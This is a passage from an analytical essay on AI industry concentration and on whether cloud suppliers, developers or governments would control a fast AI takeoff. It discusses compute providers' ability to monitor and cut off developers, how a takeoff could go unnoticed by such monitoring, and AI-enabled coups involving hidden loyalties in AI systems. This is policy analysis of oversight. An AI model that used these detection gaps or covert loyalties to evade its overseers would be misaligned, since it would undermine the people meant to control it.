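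Chipmakers aren't counted either. Several own stakes in Anthropic, but none has a share of the frontier model market, so these investments add nothing to the modified HHI.

That is probably close to the right answer for a chipmaker without a frontier model of its own. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone and has a commercial reason to keep several developers in business, because a single developer that bought most of the world's chips could bargain down the price. The shared suppliers matter more as a common point of failure. Google and Anthropic, which together have 45% of the market in the illustrative shares, both use TPUs, which Broadcom makes for Google. A serious fault in a new generation of TPUs would set back both developers, although Anthropic could shift some work to Amazon's or Nvidia's chips. So the number of developers that can fail independently of each other is lower than the number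 that compete independently.

### Chinese developers and their investors

The counts so far leave out Chinese developers. The best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, against 171 for the leading American models. Mantell and Stewart convert that gap to a lag of six to seven months. That is a long time in this field, but the illustrative count includes Amazon, whose best model may be no closer to the leaders.

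Chinese developers are important by some measures but not others. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* cites Bloomberg figures showing that the Chinese share among customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Much of the gap must come from price, since open-weight models are cheap to run. OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to switch models, while OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their sales elsewhere.

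For compute, the nearest figure comes from Bogaart and colleagues, who report that about 10% of the AI chips delivered since 2022, weighted by computing power, went to China. Chips in China aren't the same as chips used by frontier developers, but the figure is good enough for a rough test. If Chinese developers have 10% of the total and the five companies in the compute table share the other 90%, the effective number rises from 4.5 to 5.3 when one Chinese company holds the whole 10%. It approaches its maximum of 5.6 when the 10% is split among very many small companies. *Artificial Intelligence* uses the same approach for its incomplete data, squaring only the shares of the participants it can name so that its figures never overstate concentration. Including China therefore adds about one competitor to the count by compute.

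Chinese developers have the same kinds of ties to cloud companies as American ones. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, runs a large cloud business and has invested in several start-ups that compete with Qwen. In 2024 it reported buying about 36% of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, for roughly $800 million, though later funding rounds will have reduced that percentage. Tencent, which also has its own models and cloud business, has bought shares in Moonshot and Z.ai. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is the best-known exception.

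These ties have little effect on a worldwide count. If Alibaba and Moonshot each had 2% of the market, merging them would add 8 points. The ties would matter much more to a customer in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models. If Alibaba and Moonshot each had 20% of that market, a merger would add 800 points, nearly as much as one between Google and Anthropic in the illustrative count. A silent stake of 36% would add 144 points.

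## Who would hold power if one developer pulled far ahead?

In a takeoff, AI capability rises very fast, for instance because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. A developer that starts a few months ahead could then gain a lead that nobody can close. Anthropic is openly pursuing a takeoff, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", or AI that builds better AI, the core of its business plan. Cloud providers own most of the machines such a developer would use, the developer has the methods and the staff, and governments can give orders to both. Who prevails would depend heavily on how long the takeoff lasts, because contracts and construction take time to have an effect.

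### How a lead could grow

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known attempt to quantify a takeoff. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and that the leading developer's share would rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. The leader's compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year. The forecast has been slightly too low so far. It projected that the leader would have 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10–15%. It also projected that the leader would have $45 billion of revenue in 2026, a figure that OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed on an annualized basis by November.

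The scenario also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. The last column below converts each speed-up into years of progress at the ordinary human pace.

| Quarter of 2027 | Research speed-up | Progress made in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 times | 1 year |
| Second | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| Third | 50 times | 12.5 years |
| Fourth | 2,000 times | 500 years |

Measured this way, a rival that follows the same path three months behind is 12.5 years behind at the end of September. The last row is hard to take literally, and Dean says these speeds depend on the rapid progress the scenario assumes. But even at the speed in the second row, a three-month lag would amount to two and a half years.

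Dean expected the leader to start building its own data centres in late 2026, around the time Anthropic signed its first Anthropic Direct leases. In the forecast, $90 billion of spending buys the leader about 6% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. If it uses 15% to 20% of the world's compute, it still rents 60% to 70% of what it uses.

### The case for the cloud providers

The five largest owners of AI compute increased their share of the world total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, even as developers added suppliers.

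A provider can put pressure on a developer by refusing to sell it more compute, which doesn't require breaking a contract. If the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold in a year, about 70% of the compute it uses at the end of the year was added during that year. The leaders have already contracted for much of their growth in 2027, so a refusal would hurt them mainly after 2027.

A provider could also cut the developer off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that compute providers help governments regulate AI by protecting models from theft, recording how much compute each customer uses, checking what customers say they are doing, and restricting those who break the rules. They judged it "highly feasible" to revoke a customer's account, because the provider controls the hardware. The provider could also slow the customer down or stop a single job, but it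 can't single out one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data.

Knowing when to act is harder. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise a very large training run, or a model serving users at scale, and estimate how many operations it used, but could not see what the model was capable of. A takeoff would be even harder to recognise. Dean expects pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, to fall from 24% of the leader's compute in 2024 to 1% in late 2027, and research experiments to rise from 4% to 35%. Much of the rest would go to generating training data and running AI researchers, which may look much like answering customers from outside, so a provider that watched for one enormous training run could miss the takeoff.

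### The case for the developer

In a takeoff, the developer's methods would lose their value to others very quickly. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would be left with many idle machines and its own models, which are already about a generation behind. Amazon could hire some of Anthropic's researchers, but they would need weeks or months to rebuild what they had left behind, while other developers kept advancing.

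The developer can also go to court. American courts usually award money when a company breaks a commercial contract, which would do little for a developer that had lost its lead. But a judge can order a supplier to fulfill the contract when money is a poor substitute, such as when nobody else can deliver the compute. Courts can sometimes act within a month, as when Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon's order in 27 days.

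Money would help less than usual. After its listing, Anthropic had roughly $249 billion of cash and short-term investments, enough to rent its SpaceX capacity at the full current rate for more than six years. But new chips can't be made at short notice at any price, though a developer can pay another customer to give some up. Anthropic's revenue is also less secure than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that much of it comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

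A developer could instead shift compute from serving customers to research. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, about a quarter of its compute bill. Moving all of that compute to research would increase its research compute by little more than a third and leave it with no product to sell.

Better algorithms are the developer's strongest card. Suppose that a supplier with 30% of its compute leaves. The developer needs 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 times, as much work from each remaining chip. If its algorithms become three times as efficient each year (an assumed rate), that takes

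ln 1.43 / ln 3 ≈ 0.33 years

or about four months. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it takes 12 days. But experiments use compute too, and Dean expects them to become a bottleneck once AI makes research labour abundant. A developer that loses 30% of its chips would therefore also find improvements more slowly, just when it needed them most. It might recover in a few weeks, and a competitor with all its chips would use those weeks as well.

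### Three months, one year or five years

These arguments matter at different speeds.

| | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90-day cancellation notice | Runs out as the takeoff ends | Takes effect with most of the year left | Gives the developer too little time, but it can prepare in advance |
| A new data centre | Arrives too late | Helps only if construction is well under way | Can be planned, built and expanded |
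| Commitments of seven to ten years | Secure the capacity already running | Secure deliveries due that year | Still bind the developer at the end |
| Terms that matter most | Suspension rights, technology licences | Notice periods, delivery dates, first claim on new capacity | Minimum payments, prices, end dates of licences |
| Who is strongest | The developer, unless someone stops it at once | The compute suppliers | Whoever can finance construction |

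If a three-month takeoff began today, in early December 2026, no supplier's termination notice would take effect before it ended. SpaceX can't give notice to Anthropic until January, so even the first of its two agreements would run until about April. A supplier that wanted to stop the developer sooner would have to break its contract or use a right to suspend service. Standard cloud terms usually allow suspension for security risks or prohibited uses. It is not public whether OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated those rights away.

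Contracts would be least likely to stop a supplier from withholding chips if a developer were about to pull far ahead. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, and even a lawsuit over the whole contract would hardly deter Amazon's directors if they believed that Anthropic was about to dominate the economy. But they would have to notice the takeoff and agree on a response within weeks. Amazon would also own a large part of Anthropic, which would give it a reason to supply more chips. Google would be more tempted to cut Anthropic off, because that could let Gemini catch up.

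Compute suppliers have the most leverage in a **one-year takeoff**. A supplier that gives notice at the end of the first month can leave with eight months to go, and the developer can't build a replacement in that time. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists one of Anthropic's new supply deals, a lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus that appeared in a July 2026 filing. Delivery runs through 2027 and 2028, so the last of the capacity could arrive almost two and a half years after the filing. A developer in a one-year takeoff would have to rely on sites that were already under construction when the takeoff began.

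Some of those sites may also be finished late. Anthropic's amended prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors quote, says that if suppliers lose their outside financing, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". SpaceX would also have a better reason than it has today to take its chips back for Grok, since $37 billion a year in rent is small compared with a lead in a takeoff. It could threaten to do so unless Anthropic gave it much more than rent, such as shares or access to its best models.

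OpenAI has the additional problem that Microsoft could legally use most of what OpenAI discovered during the takeoff, if Microsoft still has the rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods that it gained in the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's cloud investors have no comparable licence.

After five years, the machines that exist at the start would hardly matter. They would make up less than 2% of the world's compute if the total kept growing 2.25-fold a year, and 13% even if it grew only 1.5-fold a year. A developer would also have time to add suppliers, lease its own sites and move its software to other chips. OpenAI already forecasts that its capacity in 2027 will be more than five times what it was in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which reports an internal target in the low double digits of gigawatts.

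Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run to 2033 and 2036, so they guarantee capacity throughout a five-year takeoff. Anthropic could easily afford these commitments if it had a growing lead, but they would hurt it if a rival pulled ahead. A five-year takeoff also gives competitors time to hire away staff and copy methods, so it is the least likely of the three takeoffs to leave one developer far ahead of everyone.

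### Could a government override both?

The US government could probably stop any American developer faster than a cloud provider would risk doing so. The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic stood for almost four weeks before a court suspended it, which would be nearly a third of a three-month takeoff. The ruling that most of the government's action was unlawful took six months.

A government can act through the cloud providers, since there are few of them and they control the hardware. This was the main idea of Heim and colleagues, who built their scheme on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. The order also started a process to make providers identify their foreign customers and report such runs by those customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the government lost the legal basis that Heim and colleagues had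 planned to extend. It can still demand information in other ways, but in a three-month takeoff it would need officials who already knew what to ask for.

Governments outside the United States have weaker options. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a newer projection that builds on Dean's, argues that other countries would hesitate to cut Europe off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible over five years, because Europe could build data centres in that time and use them as leverage. In a short takeoff, the data centres would help Europe only if it also had a model worth running.

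Government control also carries the danger that leaders could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work and would not necessarily refuse. The paper warns of AI that is loyal to a few leaders, loyalties hidden in AI systems, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful models. Heads of state could exploit all three, as could a developer's own executives.

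### A check on the developer, or a more powerful owner?

An outside cloud supplier is one more party that can refuse to help a developer misuse its lead. If the developer's leaders tried to use a private lead to take power, they would still need Amazon's or Google's machines, which thousands of people outside the company run. A developer that owns all its machines lacks this check. Google lacks it for its own models, because the company that would have to shut off the machines is the one that would gain from the lead.

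But a supplier is a poor judge of when to refuse service. It can't see inside the models, it earns money as long as the developer keeps growing, and three of the largest suppliers compete with their customer. Google could cut off Anthropic for the public good or to put Gemini ahead, and the public would find it hard to tell which. The freed chips would go to Google, which is already much larger than Anthropic.

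Cutting off a leading developer would have the worst result at Microsoft, which has both OpenAI's main models and a large stock of chips. If Microsoft stopped serving OpenAI, it could keep running those models itself, so the lead would pass to Microsoft without any slowdown.

Spreading compute over several suppliers makes it harder for a greedy supplier to exploit a developer and for a responsible one to restrain it. A developer that rents equally from four companies keeps three quarters of its compute if one cuts it off. Heim and colleagues warned that developers could also evade rules by dividing a training run among several providers. They wanted providers to report in the same format so that somebody could add up the pieces. A regulator with those combined records would see more than any single supplier does, and could order all the suppliers to act at once.

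A supplier's power to cut off a developer would be a better check if the supplier could not profit from using it. A contract could let the supplier suspend service only after an outside body had found a serious danger, and bar it from using the freed chips or the developer's technology for its own models during the suspension. No published contract works this way. Musk's claimed right to "reclaim" SpaceX's compute from Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harms humanity is close to the opposite, since the chips would go back to the owner of a rival developer. But an outside body would be slow, and in a three-month takeoff it would have to exist before the takeoff began.

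On balance, dependence on outside suppliers is a useful check on a leading developer over about a year, if a government or court has some say in who uses it. Over three months, this check would probably fail, and a supplier that did act quickly would be more likely to take the lead itself than to end the race.

### Could OpenAI keep its promise to step aside?

In its 2018 charter, reproduced by the policy archive ETO, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years.

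OpenAI seems less attached to its promise to step aside than it was. Sam Altman published a new set of principles in April 2026, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more political and more concerned with the present. According to Index.vn, they leave out the promise. But the charter still stands, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring, lists the promise and the rest of the charter as surviving under the terms that state attorneys general accepted in 2025.

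No published contract term requires OpenAI to keep competing. Microsoft receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, so it receives less if OpenAI sells less. The April 2026 amendment made it easier for OpenAI to assist a rival by ending the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, which had prevented OpenAI from licensing its technology to anyone else.

The rival might not want to work with OpenAI, though. Windsurf did not want its technology to reach Microsoft through OpenAI, and a developer on the verge of AGI would have far more to protect. OpenAI would probably have to give the rival safety research, staff and computing time without receiving any technology that might fall under Microsoft's licence.

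Computing time would be the most valuable thing OpenAI could give a rival, and it has contracts for about $730 billion of it. OpenAI would have to keep paying for most of this unless the suppliers agreed to a transfer. At its planned 2026 spending of $50 billion a year, two years without revenue would cost $100 billion, most of what investors promised it in February. But a leading rival in a takeoff would badly need computing time and could take over the payments. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models, since the charter does not define "stop competing" as closing ChatGPT.

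Shareholders would matter more than suppliers. If the rival were Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia would own part of both companies and could offset some of their losses on OpenAI with gains on Anthropic. Such overlapping stakes weaken competition in ordinary times, but they would make it easier to stop a race. SoftBank, which owns no part of Anthropic, would have good reason to sue. If the rival were Google, most of OpenAI's large investors would lose money.

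OpenAI's directors would have some legal protection. The Week (2026) notes that the board generally decides how to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. On safety and security, the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general requires directors to consider only the mission. But the directors may not be neutral. Fortune (2026) reports that the board now includes investors who receive a share of OpenAI's profits, and that OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

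Competition law may be a bigger obstacle than any investor to an agreement between leading developers to stop competing. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements, however good the reason. The companies would want the government's approval first, which they might get in a five-year takeoff but probably not in a three-month one.

OpenAI would also have to admit it was losing. The leading models are so close that it could nearly always argue that it was as near to AGI as its rival, or that the rival was not careful enough to deserve help. Anthropic has made no stronger commitment to stop alone. According to Mowshowitz, it says any slowdown at the frontier has to involve the whole industry.
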